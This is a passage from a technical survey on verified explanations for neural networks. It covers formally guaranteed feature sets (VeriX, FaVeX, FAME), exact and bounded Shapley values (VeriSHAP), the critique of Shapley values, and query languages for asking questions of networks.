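To find all the causes, their algorithm tries candidate sets in order of size. For each candidate, it uses branch and bound, with interval bounds on the network's output, to decide which of the other features follow their rules and which stay at their actual values. On synthetic causal models, it completed every run with up to 28 features within three minutes, but timed out on a third of the runs with 30 features and on all runs with 34. With ten features, increasing the network's size from 96 to 8,160 hidden units had little effect on the running time.

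Strobel and colleagues also ran the analysis as if the features were independent. On the synthetic data, this produced 59% more causes, which were 20% larger on average, and found only a third of the true minimal causes. Almost three quarters of the sets it returned were valid but contained unnecessary features. This is expected because, if high expenses lead to negative cash flow, changing the expenses changes both, whereas an analysis that treats them as independent has to change each separately.

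A case study used a network that selects households in the US food-assistance programme SNAP for benefit reviews. Across 11 cases, ignoring the dependencies raised the median number of causes from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes were spurious, meaning that they are not causes under the causal model that the researchers built from the programme's regulations. An error in that model would therefore distort the comparison. Even with the dependencies included, a median of 23 causes per decision is a lot for a reviewer to read.

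### VeriX and FaVeX

The deletion algorithm is much harder to apply to image classifiers, because every pixel is a feature and needs its own query. *VeriX* (2022) applied the algorithm to images, letting the brightness of each free pixel change by at most ε. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced its successor, VeriX+, which can free a long run of unimportant pixels quickly because it tries to free a whole batch with one query. If it can't free the whole batch, it halves the batch and tries again.

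FaVeX, which De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, first described in a December 2025 preprint and then presented at the ECOOP conference, adds three improvements:

- Once it meets a single pixel that it can't free, it gives up on batches and tests the remaining pixels one at a time. By then, large batches rarely succeed.
- It saves the case splits from one query and starts the next query from them, since consecutive queries usually differ by only one pixel.
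- It looks for a counterexample near the point that came closest to changing the prediction in the previous query, and varies only the newly freed pixel.

De Palma and colleagues compared FaVeX with one-at-a-time deletion and with binary search, using the same verifier for all three. The table gives averages over 100 images for networks with two hidden layers. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs.

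| Hidden units | Images | Features in the set | One at a time | Binary search | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Handwritten digits | 71 | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
| 20 | Traffic signs | 352 | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s |
| 100 | Handwritten digits | 83 | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
| 100 | Traffic signs | 287 | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s |
| 100 | CIFAR-10 | 204 | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s |

The new search for counterexamples accounts for much of the gain. Reusing case splits cut the time by more than 40% on two of the 100-unit networks, but it didn't help on larger convolutional networks.

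### What verifier-optimal explanations concede

The deletion algorithm finds a minimal set only if the verifier answers every query. On large networks, many queries time out. The usual response is to fix the feature being tested again, which keeps the guarantee but may leave unnecessary features in the set. De Palma and colleagues tried this on convolutional networks with about 25,000 and 230,000 hidden units, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. The verifier found no counterexamples, so every feature in the resulting sets was there because its query had timed out. The sets were sufficient, but there was no evidence that any particular pixel was needed.

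Their alternative, a verifier-optimal explanation, sorts the features into three groups: features that the verifier has proved can vary together without changing the prediction, features for which it has found counterexamples, and undecided features. The important change is that undecided features remain free in later queries. This enlarges the set of inputs to search, which makes counterexamples easier to find and lets many queries finish before the time limit.

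| Network | Images | Standard: features in the set | Standard: time | Verifier-optimal: counterexample found | Verifier-optimal: undecided | Verifier-optimal: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | Digits | 248 | 45 min | 160 | 94 | 10 min |
| 3 layers | CIFAR-10 | 461 | 2.5 h | 210 | 252 | 19 min |
| 7 layers | Digits | 452 | 4.0 h | 207 | 249 | 74 min |
| 7 layers | CIFAR-10 | 731 | 7.1 h | 467 | 266 | 109 min |

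These are averages over ten images for the three-layer networks and only three images for the seven-layer networks. The total number of features hardly changes, but at least about half of them now come with a counterexample. In one digit, the pixels with counterexamples outlined the changes that would turn it into another digit, while the full set covered much of the image.

Including a feature in the explanation means less under the new definition, because a counterexample for one feature may also depend on changes in undecided features and so doesn't prove that the feature matters by itself. In the paper's nine-feature example, a classifier for breast cancer data, the verifier proves under the standard definition that features 1 to 5 and feature 8 can all vary together without changing the prediction, which leaves 6, 7 and 9 as the explanation. Under the new definition, feature 7 is undecided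 and stays free. The verifier then finds a counterexample for feature 8, which is added to the explanation as one of its more important features, although the first analysis had proved it unnecessary. The formal definition rules this out, since it requires that the verifier be unable to add any feature of the explanation to the proven group.

The result also depends on the verifier and the time limit. On a faster computer, a feature could fall into a different group even though the network is the same. With a complete verifier and unlimited time, no feature would be undecided, and the new definition would give an ordinary abductive explanation.

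### Order and size

When several minimal sets exist, the order in which the algorithm deletes features determines which one it finds. In the example network, if each feature may change by at most 0.16, freeing x1 first leaves {x2} and freeing x2 first leaves {x1}. Both sets are correct, but a user who saw only one would not learn that fixing the other feature also guarantees the prediction.

On images, the order also affects the size of the sets, as De Palma and colleagues found by running FaVeX with several orders. On the 100-unit traffic-sign network, the original VeriX order gave sets of 852 features on average, while FaVeX's order gave 287. For each pixel, FaVeX computes a lower bound on the classifier's margin with only that pixel free, then starts with the pixels that have the largest bounds. No order gave the smallest sets on every network. On the seven-layer digit network, the VeriX+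 order gave the smallest sets, with 429 features, and one of FaVeX's two orders gave 552.

Boumazouza and colleagues point out that choosing a good order is circular, because it requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation should reveal. A heuristic can supply a first guess, and Marques-Silva reports that researchers have used a solver to correct and shorten heuristic explanations. The guess affects which set the algorithm finds and how long it takes, but the verifier still has to prove that the set is sufficient.

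The sets for large image classifiers are too big to read as lists. On the seven-layer digit network, the average explanation contained about 457 of the 784 pixels. De Palma and colleagues note that an explanation takes around an hour even though networks of this size are small for many applications. The method is better suited to data with a few dozen meaningful features, such as a loan application, although the timing experiments used only images.

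### Freeing many features at once

Testing features separately and then freeing all that pass is unsound, though it would avoid the choice of order. With a limit of 0.16 in the example network, the prediction holds under any change in x1 alone or in x2 alone, but it can fail when both change.

FAME (Boumazouza et al., ICLR 2026) uses linear bound propagation to account for such combinations. The bounds give a guaranteed margin at the input and, for each feature, the most that freeing it could reduce that margin. If the maximum reductions for a batch of features add up to less than the margin, the whole batch can vary at once without changing the prediction.

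With a limit of 0.1 in the example, the margin is 0.6. Freeing x1 uses 0.1 of it and freeing x2 uses 0.3, for a total of 0.4, so the method frees both features without a separate query for either. With a limit of 0.16, unit 2 can switch off, and the looser bounds reduce the margin to 0.54. Freeing x1 now uses 0.19 and freeing x2 uses 0.45. The margin is large enough to free either feature alone but not both, so the method frees x1, which uses less of the margin, and keeps x2 fixed.

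A classifier with many classes has a separate margin over each rival class. Choosing the largest batch of features that stays within all these margins is an NP-hard knapsack problem, so FAME repeatedly adds the feature that uses the smallest share of its tightest margin. It then recomputes the bounds, assuming that only a limited number of further features can change. This tightens the bounds and often frees more features. Finally, FAME tests the remaining features using the same kind of bounds.

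The result is sufficient, but it is minimal only relative to the bounds, which may be too loose to free some unnecessary features. To remove these, the user can run VeriX+ with an exact verifier on what is left. Boumazouza and colleagues report these averages, for images whose prediction could change within the limit:

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s | 224 features, 14 s |
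| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s | 114 features, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s | 322 features, 138 s |

FAME alone is faster than VeriX+ on all four networks and finds smaller sets on three. Its sets are larger on the fully connected traffic-sign network, although Boumazouza and colleagues claim consistent gains in size. The average on that network after a single round was only 243 features, which is odd because later rounds are supposed to shrink the sets by freeing more features. The fully connected networks have only 20 hidden units each, so these results are little evidence of how FAME performs on large networks. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced explanations for a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, a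 deeper type of network for which they consider exact methods impractical.

### Turning sets into scores

A user can start comparing features by checking which abductive explanations contain them. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and necessary if it belongs to all of them. By the hitting-set duality, a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some contrastive explanation. It is necessary exactly when changing it alone can alter the prediction.

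Checking whether a feature is necessary therefore takes only one verifier query. Necessity also connects these sets to the output ranges computed earlier. On the full square, the range for x1 at a reaches down to 0, so x1 is necessary. Under the constraint x2 ≤ x1, the range stays above 0, so x1 is no longer necessary. It is also irrelevant, because {x2} is the only abductive explanation. Relevance can be harder to establish than necessity, since the solver may have to search many sets before finding one that contains the feature.

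Formal feature attribution turns membership into a number, the share of all abductive explanations that contain the feature. For the prediction "F is positive" at a, it gives these scores:

| Admissible inputs | Abductive explanations | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full square | {x1, x2} | 1 | 1 |
| Full square with x2 ≤ x1 | {x2} | 0 | 1 |
| Changes of at most 0.16 in each feature | {x1} and {x2} | 0.5 | 0.5 |

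A score of 1 means that the feature is necessary, and a score of 0 means that it is irrelevant, which is not true of Shapley values. Scores in between are harder to interpret. None of the scores measure how far a feature moves the output. For example, both features score 1 on the full square, although x2 has an output range three times as large.

The share also does not depend on the size of the sets. In the three-feature example with explanations {1} and {2, 3}, all three features score 0.5, even though feature 1 guarantees the prediction alone and features 2 and 3 do so only together. Duplicating a feature distorts the scores further. If feature 4 is an exact copy of feature 3, {2, 4} becomes a third explanation. The score of feature 2 rises to 2/3 and that of feature 1 falls to 1/3, although their roles in the network have not changed.

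Computing the exact share requires a complete list of abductive explanations, and that list can be very long. Suppose a model has 20 yes-or-no features and its prediction changes only if at least 11 of them change. Any ten features then form an abductive explanation, so there are 184,756 explanations in total.

The duality gives a systematic way to build the list. At each step, the solver finds a set that hits every contrastive explanation found so far and doesn't contain any abductive explanation already on the list. If the verifier proves that the set is sufficient, the deletion algorithm shrinks it to a new abductive explanation. Otherwise, the features outside the set contain a new contrastive explanation. The list is complete when no such set remains. If the user stops earlier, every feature that has appeared in an explanation is relevant, but the shares may be very inaccurate because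 they depend on which explanations the search found first.

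## Shapley values computed exactly or within proven bounds

Shapley values also score every feature by dividing the prediction among the features. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. In a neural network, the features correspond to the members and the output to the earnings.

The calculation needs a value function v(S), a rule that says what the output is worth when only the features in the set S are known. Suppose the features of an input become known one at a time, in random order. Each feature changes v by some amount when its turn comes, and its Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

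φ_i = Σ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The difference in brackets is i's marginal contribution to S.

No other way of dividing the total meets four requirements, which *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) lists as efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity:

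- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between v with all features known and v with none known.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every set get equal values.
- Dummy: a feature that contributes nothing to any set gets 0.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's value is the sum of its values under the two.

These requirements settle how to divide v among the features, but they leave the choice of v to the user.

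### The value function decides the answer

The simplest value function replaces every unknown feature with a fixed baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0) and the usual input a = (0.8, 0.6), the example network gives v(∅) = F(0, 0) = 0, v({1}) = F(0.8, 0) = −0.8, v({2}) = F(0, 0.6) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = 0.6. Feature 1 contributes −0.8 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.1. Feature 2 contributes 0 if it comes first and 1.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.7.

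Most applications average over values of the unknown features instead of using a single baseline. If the unknown features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the Shapley values are about 0.237 and 0.197. If the inputs are uniform over the triangle x2 ≤ x1, and v(S) averages only over inputs in the triangle that match a on the known features, the Shapley values are 0.025 and 0.575.

| Value function | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | φ1 | φ2 |
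|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Independent uniform inputs | 0.167 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.237 | 0.197 |
| Uniform with x2 ≤ x1, conditional | 0 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.575 |
| Uniform with x2 ≤ x1, marginal | 0 | −0.128 | 0.437 | 0.017 | 0.583 |

All four rows give exact Shapley values for the same network at the same input. But x1 has a slightly negative value in the first row, matters more than x2 in the second, and hardly matters in the last two. A report of a Shapley value is therefore incomplete unless it states the value function and input distribution used.

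### Marginal or conditional expectations

The last two rows differ in how they fill in the unknown features. A marginal value function (many papers call it interventional) draws their values from the data without regard to the known features. A conditional value function draws them only from inputs that agree with the known features.

In the debt example, when only the card debt of 0.6 is known, the marginal version averages over total debts from the whole population, 36% of which are smaller than the card debt. The conditional version leaves out these impossible cases, which raises v({2}) from 0.437 to 0.6. It also raises v({1}) by a similar amount. With two features, only the difference between v({1}) and v({2}) affects how they share the total, so the two versions give similar results here. The large change from the second row of the table comes from the new distribution, not the conditioning.

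Researchers disagree about which value function is the usual one. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the marginal value function the most common, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional one standard. Both cite the 2017 paper in which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP.

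Researchers disagree about whether to use the marginal or the conditional version of Shapley values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal version for almost all purposes, because the conditional version treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management. They argue that the marginal version evaluates the model at points that never occur in the data, which can produce implausibly large attributions for strongly correlated features.

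The first group worries that the conditional version can give credit to a feature the network ignores. Suppose the output is simply x2, both features average 0.5, and x1 always equals x2. For an applicant with 0.8 in both, the marginal version gives x1 a value of 0 and x2 a value of 0.3. The conditional version gives each 0.15, because knowing x1 also tells you x2. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) concludes from effects like this that the conditional approach is fundamentally flawed when features are correlated.

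That conclusion is too strong, because the disagreement is about which inputs are admissible. A developer who wants to know what the network does with x1 has a reason to separate it from x2, even though no real applicant has different values for the two. A user who has ruled out applicants with different values wants an answer about the remaining applicants, and for them x1 does reveal the output. Similarly, x1 alone was a sufficient set in the last section under the constraint x1 = x2, because fixing it guaranteed the prediction. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) also argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on the application.

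Constraints alone are not enough to compute the conditional version. The condition x2 ≤ x1 specifies which inputs can occur but not how often, so the table also assumes a uniform distribution. Analysts usually don't know the conditional distribution and have to estimate it, and an exact calculation on an estimated distribution inherits the error. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that variants restricted to realistic inputs need generative models or assumptions that often don't suit systems that must respond quickly. The marginal version needs only a sample of data, which is probably why most exact methods use it.

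### Bounding many sets at once

With n features, each Shapley value is a sum over the 2^(n−1) sets of the other features, and computing it exactly for a neural network is #P-hard. Earlier exact methods for general networks evaluated every set. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, introduces VeriSHAP, which uses a verifier's bound propagation to handle many sets together.

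To bound the value of feature i, VeriSHAP divides the sets of other features into branches. A branch has a list of included features, which all its sets contain, and a list of excluded features, which none of them contain. The remaining features are undecided. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with one branch in which every feature except i is undecided.
2. Compute lower and upper bounds on i's marginal contribution that hold for every set in the branch.
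3. Multiply each branch's bounds by the branch's weight and add up the results. The totals are a lower and an upper bound on the Shapley value.
4. If the bounds are too far apart, choose a branch and an undecided feature, and split the branch into one that includes the feature and one that excludes it. Return to step 2.

The weight of a branch is the sum of the Shapley weights of all its sets. Adding them up one by one would defeat the purpose, but Boetius and colleagues prove a short formula. If a branch includes r features and has decided s in total, its weight is

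1/((s + 1)·C(s, r)),

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r features from s. This is the chance that, in a random order, all the included features come before i and all the excluded ones come after it. The undecided features can come anywhere, so their number makes no difference. A branch with one included feature has weight 1/2, for example, and a branch with one included and one excluded feature has weight 1/6, whether the network has three features or three hundred.

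Bound propagation works on ranges of numbers, so VeriSHAP represents sets of features as numbers. It gives each feature a variable m between 0 and 1 and feeds the network m times the feature's actual value plus (1 − m) times its background value. An included feature has m = 1, an excluded feature has m = 0, and an undecided feature can take any value from 0 to 1. The values strictly between 0 and 1 correspond to no set, which could loosen the bounds. On the three datasets where Boetius and colleagues measured this effect, it was marginal, and nearly all the looseness came from bound propagation itself.

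In the example network with a baseline of (0, 0), bounding the Shapley value of feature 1 starts with feature 2 undecided, so x2 ranges from 0 to 0.6. If x1 is 0, both hidden units are off and the output is 0. If x1 is 0.8, unit 1 lies between 0 and 0.4 and unit 2 between 0.2 and 0.8, so the output lies between −0.8 and 0.6. The Shapley value therefore lies in [−0.8, 0.6]. Splitting on feature 2 gives two branches, each with weight 1/2. Feature 1's contribution is exactly −0.8 where feature 2 is excluded and exactly 0.6 where it is included, so both bounds become −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1.

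With two features, one split reduces each branch to a single set, so VeriSHAP saves no work over evaluating every set. It saves work when a feature's contribution is the same throughout a larger branch. Suppose the network had 20 more features, each of which only added a multiple of its value to the output. These features would not affect the contribution of x1, and linear bound propagation would detect this because their terms cancel. The same two branches would then be enough to determine x1's Shapley value, although together they would contain about two million sets.

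If a model is linear in all its features, each contribution is constant, so the first bounds are exact. The bounds are also exact within any branch that stays inside one linear piece of a ReLU network. In the worst case, VeriSHAP keeps splitting until every branch contains a single set, and it takes an exponential number of steps to return the exact value. The user can stop at any point and keep valid bounds.

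The full algorithm gives up part of this advantage to bound all features at once. It bounds v(S) over branches of all possible sets, rather than each feature's contribution separately, and derives every feature's limits from the results, which avoids repeating work. But v(S) varies with S even for a linear model. If the output is x1 + x2, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), v ranges from 0 to 2, and the first bounds on each Shapley value are −2 and 2, although the exact value is 1. The proof that the bounds are immediately exact for linear models therefore applies only to the version that treats features one at a time.

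### What VeriSHAP can compute

Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with ExactSHAP, an optimised routine in the SHAP software that evaluates every set. They used ten inputs from each dataset, a marginal value function with 100 background rows and a graphics processor with 48 GB of memory. The table gives median times. "Within 10%" means that each Shapley value is known to within ±10% of the network's output, and a dash means that the method ran out of memory or took more than ten minutes.

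| Data | Features | ExactSHAP | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushrooms | 22 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit-card default | 23 | – | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Cars | 25 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel faults | 27 | – | 37 s | 322 s | – |
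| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – | – |

VeriSHAP could not compute tight bounds on three further datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features. The Sonar row shows that the number of features alone doesn't determine the difficulty. The width of the first bounds is a better predictor. It correlated strongly with the number of branches needed later, so users can tell early when a case is too hard.

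The table overstates VeriSHAP's lead in exact computation. ExactSHAP took only 9 seconds for 20 features and failed at 22 because it ran out of memory. If time grows in proportion to the number of feature subsets, a version that processed them in batches would need about five minutes for 25 features, which is close to VeriSHAP's time. This estimate is rough because the networks differ. Batching would not make exact computation feasible for the larger datasets, because 60 features have more than 10^18 subsets.

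The bounds for those datasets can also be too wide to show whether most Shapley values are positive or negative. If 60 features equally shared a total as large as the output, each would get 1.7% of it, which is much smaller than bounds of plus or minus 10%. In a separate test on one Sonar input, VeriSHAP with linear bounds narrowed the Shapley value bounds to 1.13% within 400 seconds, compared with 28.77% with plain intervals. However, plain intervals reached exact values sooner on the smaller datasets.

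The networks in the table have between 8 and 192 hidden units, but size may not be the main obstacle. Boetius and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of up to 32,768 units on the mushroom data, and the time to compute exact values grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. They suggest that these networks all learned similar decision boundaries, so larger ones didn't need many more splits. On a harder task, the time might grow faster. The activation function mattered more on the mushroom data. Replacing ReLU with tanh, a smooth curve, raised the time from 25 to 670 seconds.

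On one image of a handwritten digit, VeriSHAP computed exact values for 64 square patches in 34 seconds, and the pattern was visible after 25 seconds. It could do this because v stayed constant over large numbers of sets. The baseline was an all-zero image, which is black like most of the background in these pictures. Replacing a black patch with another black patch changes nothing, so this case was probably easier than would be expected for 64 patches.

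In all these results, "exact" means exact for the chosen background. A different sample of 100 rows would give different Shapley values, and VeriSHAP's bounds don't cover that variation. Because the method combines an applicant's features with those of the background rows, it can evaluate the network on applicants whom the user's constraints exclude, such as one with more card debt than total debt.

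### Checking the estimators

Most users estimate Shapley values from a sample of sets. KernelSHAP, the best-known estimator, fits a weighted linear model to the values of the sampled sets. Boetius and colleagues compared KernelSHAP and a newer estimator, TreeMSR, with exact values for the mushroom, credit-card and car data. Neither estimator matched VeriSHAP's accuracy, even when they increased the number of samples until memory ran out.

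A single run of KernelSHAP took about one to four seconds but gives no indication of its error. Boetius and colleagues therefore repeated each estimate 100 times, which took between two and six minutes for KernelSHAP and between two and fifteen for TreeMSR. VeriSHAP computed the exact values faster than either set of repeated runs on the mushroom and car data, and in about the same time on the credit-card data. However, ten repetitions would take a tenth of the time and still show roughly how much the estimates vary. An estimator may be enough for a user who needs only the ranking of the top few features, but a user who has to defend a particular figure needs bounds.

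Exact values also let researchers test the estimators on networks with more features than before. Earlier tests relied on small networks or on tree models, for which exact values are easy to compute. LeverageSHAP, which chooses its samples more carefully than KernelSHAP, had a lower mean squared error, as it did in earlier tests with fewer features. TreeMSR's accuracy varied widely between datasets, which had not been apparent when its developers tested it on tree models, so rankings of estimators from the earlier tests don't always carry over to networks with more features.

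### Credit for irrelevant features

An exact Shapley value can still be a poor measure of importance. In a series of papers that began with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and co-authors compared exact Shapley values with feature relevance. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. They found models in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of 0 and an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. In one decision tree in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the feature with the largest absolute Shapley value is irrelevant.

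Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes-or-no features. If x1 = 1, the output is 1. If x1 = 0, the output is −0.5 when x2 = 0 and 1.5 when x2 = 1. The input to explain is (1, 1). Fixing x1 guarantees the output of 1 whatever x2 is, so {x1} is the only abductive explanation and x2 is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the value function gives:

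- v(∅) = 0.75
- v({1}) = 1
- v({2}) = 1.25
- v({1, 2}) = 1

Feature 1 contributes 0.25 if it comes first and −0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 contributes 0.5 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. Only feature 2 has a nonzero Shapley value, even though feature 1 determines the output at this input and feature 2 makes no difference to it.

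*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the result to Lipschitz-continuous functions, whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate, so the failure doesn't depend on jumps between outputs. ReLU networks are also Lipschitz-continuous, and the example network shows a mild case of the failure. Under the constraint x2 ≤ x1, x1 is irrelevant to the prediction "F is positive" at a. But if v is the conditional probability that F is positive, the Shapley value of x1 is 1/12, compared with 7/12 for x2.

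Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, answer several objections to this criticism. To address the objection that the examples are artificial, they searched two published decision trees for inputs where some irrelevant feature has a larger absolute Shapley value than some relevant one. They found 151 such inputs out of 768 in a tree for diagnosing meningococcal disease and 82 out of 486 in a tree for judging whether a melon is ripe. In five decision diagrams built from public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. These are small models with discrete features, and the calculations treat all inputs as equally likely, so the rates for neural networks on real data could be quite different.

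Another objection is that the critics chose the wrong value function. Huang and Marques-Silva report that value functions using baselines did even worse in their first experiments. In the two-feature example, a baseline of (0, 0) gives the relevant feature 0.5 and the irrelevant one 1. A baseline of (0, 1) gives them −0.5 and 0. The score for the irrelevant feature is then correct, but only because the baseline has the same x2 as the input.

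The most serious objection is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that they cannot imagine any interpretation of such scores that would not mislead. They also point to a 2010 paper that recommended Shapley values partly because a feature with no influence gets 0. But the dummy requirement guarantees a 0 only for features that never change v, and x2 changes the output when x1 = 0. Someone who knew only that x2 = 1 would be right to raise the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25. The score of 0.25 for x2 makes sense as an average over such states of partial knowledge.

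One patient in the disease tree shows how both readings can be reasonable. The tree predicts the disease, and the patient's age guarantees that prediction when combined with either place of residence or the absence of vomiting. Petechiae, small red spots on the skin, are irrelevant, yet their absence gets a Shapley value of −0.143, while residence and vomiting get only 0.045 each. The value is negative because petechiae guarantee the diagnosis in other cases, so learning that a patient has none lowers the average prediction. A doctor weighing the evidence might find the negative score sensible, but the score would mislead a doctor who wants to know what would change this diagnosis, because petechiae play no part in any minimal change that would reverse it.

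The 0 for the relevant feature is harder to defend. It arises because two opposite effects cancel, as slopes of 1 and −1 did in the averages over linear pieces. A user who sees only the 0 can't tell whether the effects cancel or the model ignores the feature. The user could tell from the individual contributions, 0.25 and −0.25, but SHAP's usual output does not include them.

### A value function based on guarantees

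The critics' remedy keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the value function. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), v(S) is 1 if S is a sufficient set for the prediction and 0 otherwise. Political scientists use the same kind of function to measure voting power, since a coalition either has enough votes to pass a motion or doesn't. If features are revealed in random order, a feature's value is the probability that the prediction becomes guaranteed when that feature is revealed. This value is 0 if and only if the feature is irrelevant, and it does not depend on the numbers the model assigns to its classes. In the two-feature example, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0.

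This also improves on the share of abductive explanations that contain a feature, the score that ended the last section:

| Abductive explanations | Share of explanations | Shapley value based on guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} (example network, full square) | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| {2} (example network, x2 ≤ x1) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| {1} and {2, 3} | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 |
| {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, where 4 copies 3 | 0.33, 0.67, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.58, 0.25, 0.08, 0.08 |

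In the third row, feature 1 now gets more credit because it guarantees the prediction on its own. Adding a copy of feature 3 still changes the scores, but feature 1 stays first. With the simple shares, adding the copy puts feature 2 ahead of feature 1.

Like the simple shares, though, these values don't measure how far a feature moves the output, or in which direction. For numerical outputs, the user also has to choose a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same. Under the constraint x2 ≤ x1, fixing x2 at 0.6 keeps the output of the example network within 0.2 of F(a). With a tolerance of 0.2, x2 therefore gets all the credit, but at 0.19 the features get 0.5 each.

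Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a program that estimates the new values by sampling. They measured how well the two agreed on the top five features, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the highest ranks. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, but their averages for the 11 datasets range from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flowers. Agreement was fairly good on some small problems and poor on most larger ones. The comparison can show only that the two definitions differ in practice, because there was no independent standard of importance for choosing between them.

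For complex models, nuSHAP also checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. It counts a set of features S as sufficient if every sampled input that shares the explained input's values on S gets the same prediction. This check is much weaker than a verifier's proof. With few samples and many features, often no other sampled input shares those values, so S passes automatically.

Computing exact values would require a verifier to decide which sets of features are sufficient. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that the new value functions are at least as hard to compute as the old ones. However, adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, which could help. If the included features of a branch are already sufficient, feature i contributes nothing to any set in that branch. The same is true if all the features that the branch does not exclude are insufficient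 together. Two verifier queries could therefore settle a branch with millions of sets, without bounding any averages. Boetius and colleagues, who say they are not defending SHAP's axioms, name value functions of this kind as a possible extension of VeriSHAP.

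## Languages for posing the questions, and what they cannot express

Each measure of contribution described so far has its own algorithm, and a user with a slightly different question needs a new one. Databases avoid this problem with query languages such as SQL, in which the user describes the result they want and the software works out how to compute it. Grohe and colleagues propose treating neural networks the same way. They point out that a user can look up Anne's salary in a table of employees, but can also ask how many people earn less than Anne or whether any two people earn the same. Running a network on an input and reading the output is like looking up Anne's salary.

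*EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single kind of explanation suits every user, model and application, and that the most informative one often combines several criteria. A language lets users combine these criteria freely. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2026) adds that data science teams could use a language to search their large collections of trained models by what the models compute. Platforms such as MLflow can search only the models' records. If a language is precisely defined, researchers can also prove that it cannot express a given question, which saves others from looking for a formula that doesn't exist.

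### The network as a black box

The simplest language is first-order logic over the real numbers, written FO(R, F), which treats the network as a function F and ignores its internal structure. Its formulas compare expressions built from variables, constants and outputs of F by addition and multiplication. They can combine these comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", and quantify over the real numbers with ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("for some"). The linear fragment allows multiplication only by fixed rational numbers, so it includes 3·x1 − 4·x2 but not x1·x2.

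A user's constraints are simply further conditions in the formula. For the example network, let C(x1, x2) stand for 0 ≤ x2 ≤ x1 ≤ 1. The statement "the output barely depends on feature 2" then becomes:

∀x1 ∀x2 ∀z: if C(x1, x2) and C(x1, z), then |F(x1, x2) − F(x1, z)| < ε.

F appears with two different inputs, so the solver needed two copies of the network for this kind of question. The formula is true exactly when ε is greater than 3, the worst-case effect of feature 2.

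The smallest-change contribution takes two steps. For feature 1 at an input (a1, a2), let change(r) be the condition that r > 0 and, for s = r or s = −r,

C(a1 + s, a2) and |F(a1 + s, a2) − F(a1, a2)| ≥ ε.

The smallest change is then the r that satisfies:

change(r), and ∀q: if change(q), then r ≤ q.

At a = (0.8, 0.6) with ε = 0.5, no r satisfies this formula, which corresponds to a contribution of 0. If C requires only that both features lie between 0 and 1, the formula has the single solution r = 0.35. The contribution is the number c with c·r = 1. This equation multiplies two unknowns, so it needs the full language, but a user of the linear fragment can find r and calculate 1/r. For nearest counterfactuals, the linear fragment can express distance as the sum of the changes or as the largest single change. Straight-line distance involves squares, so it needs the full language.

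### What verifiers already cover

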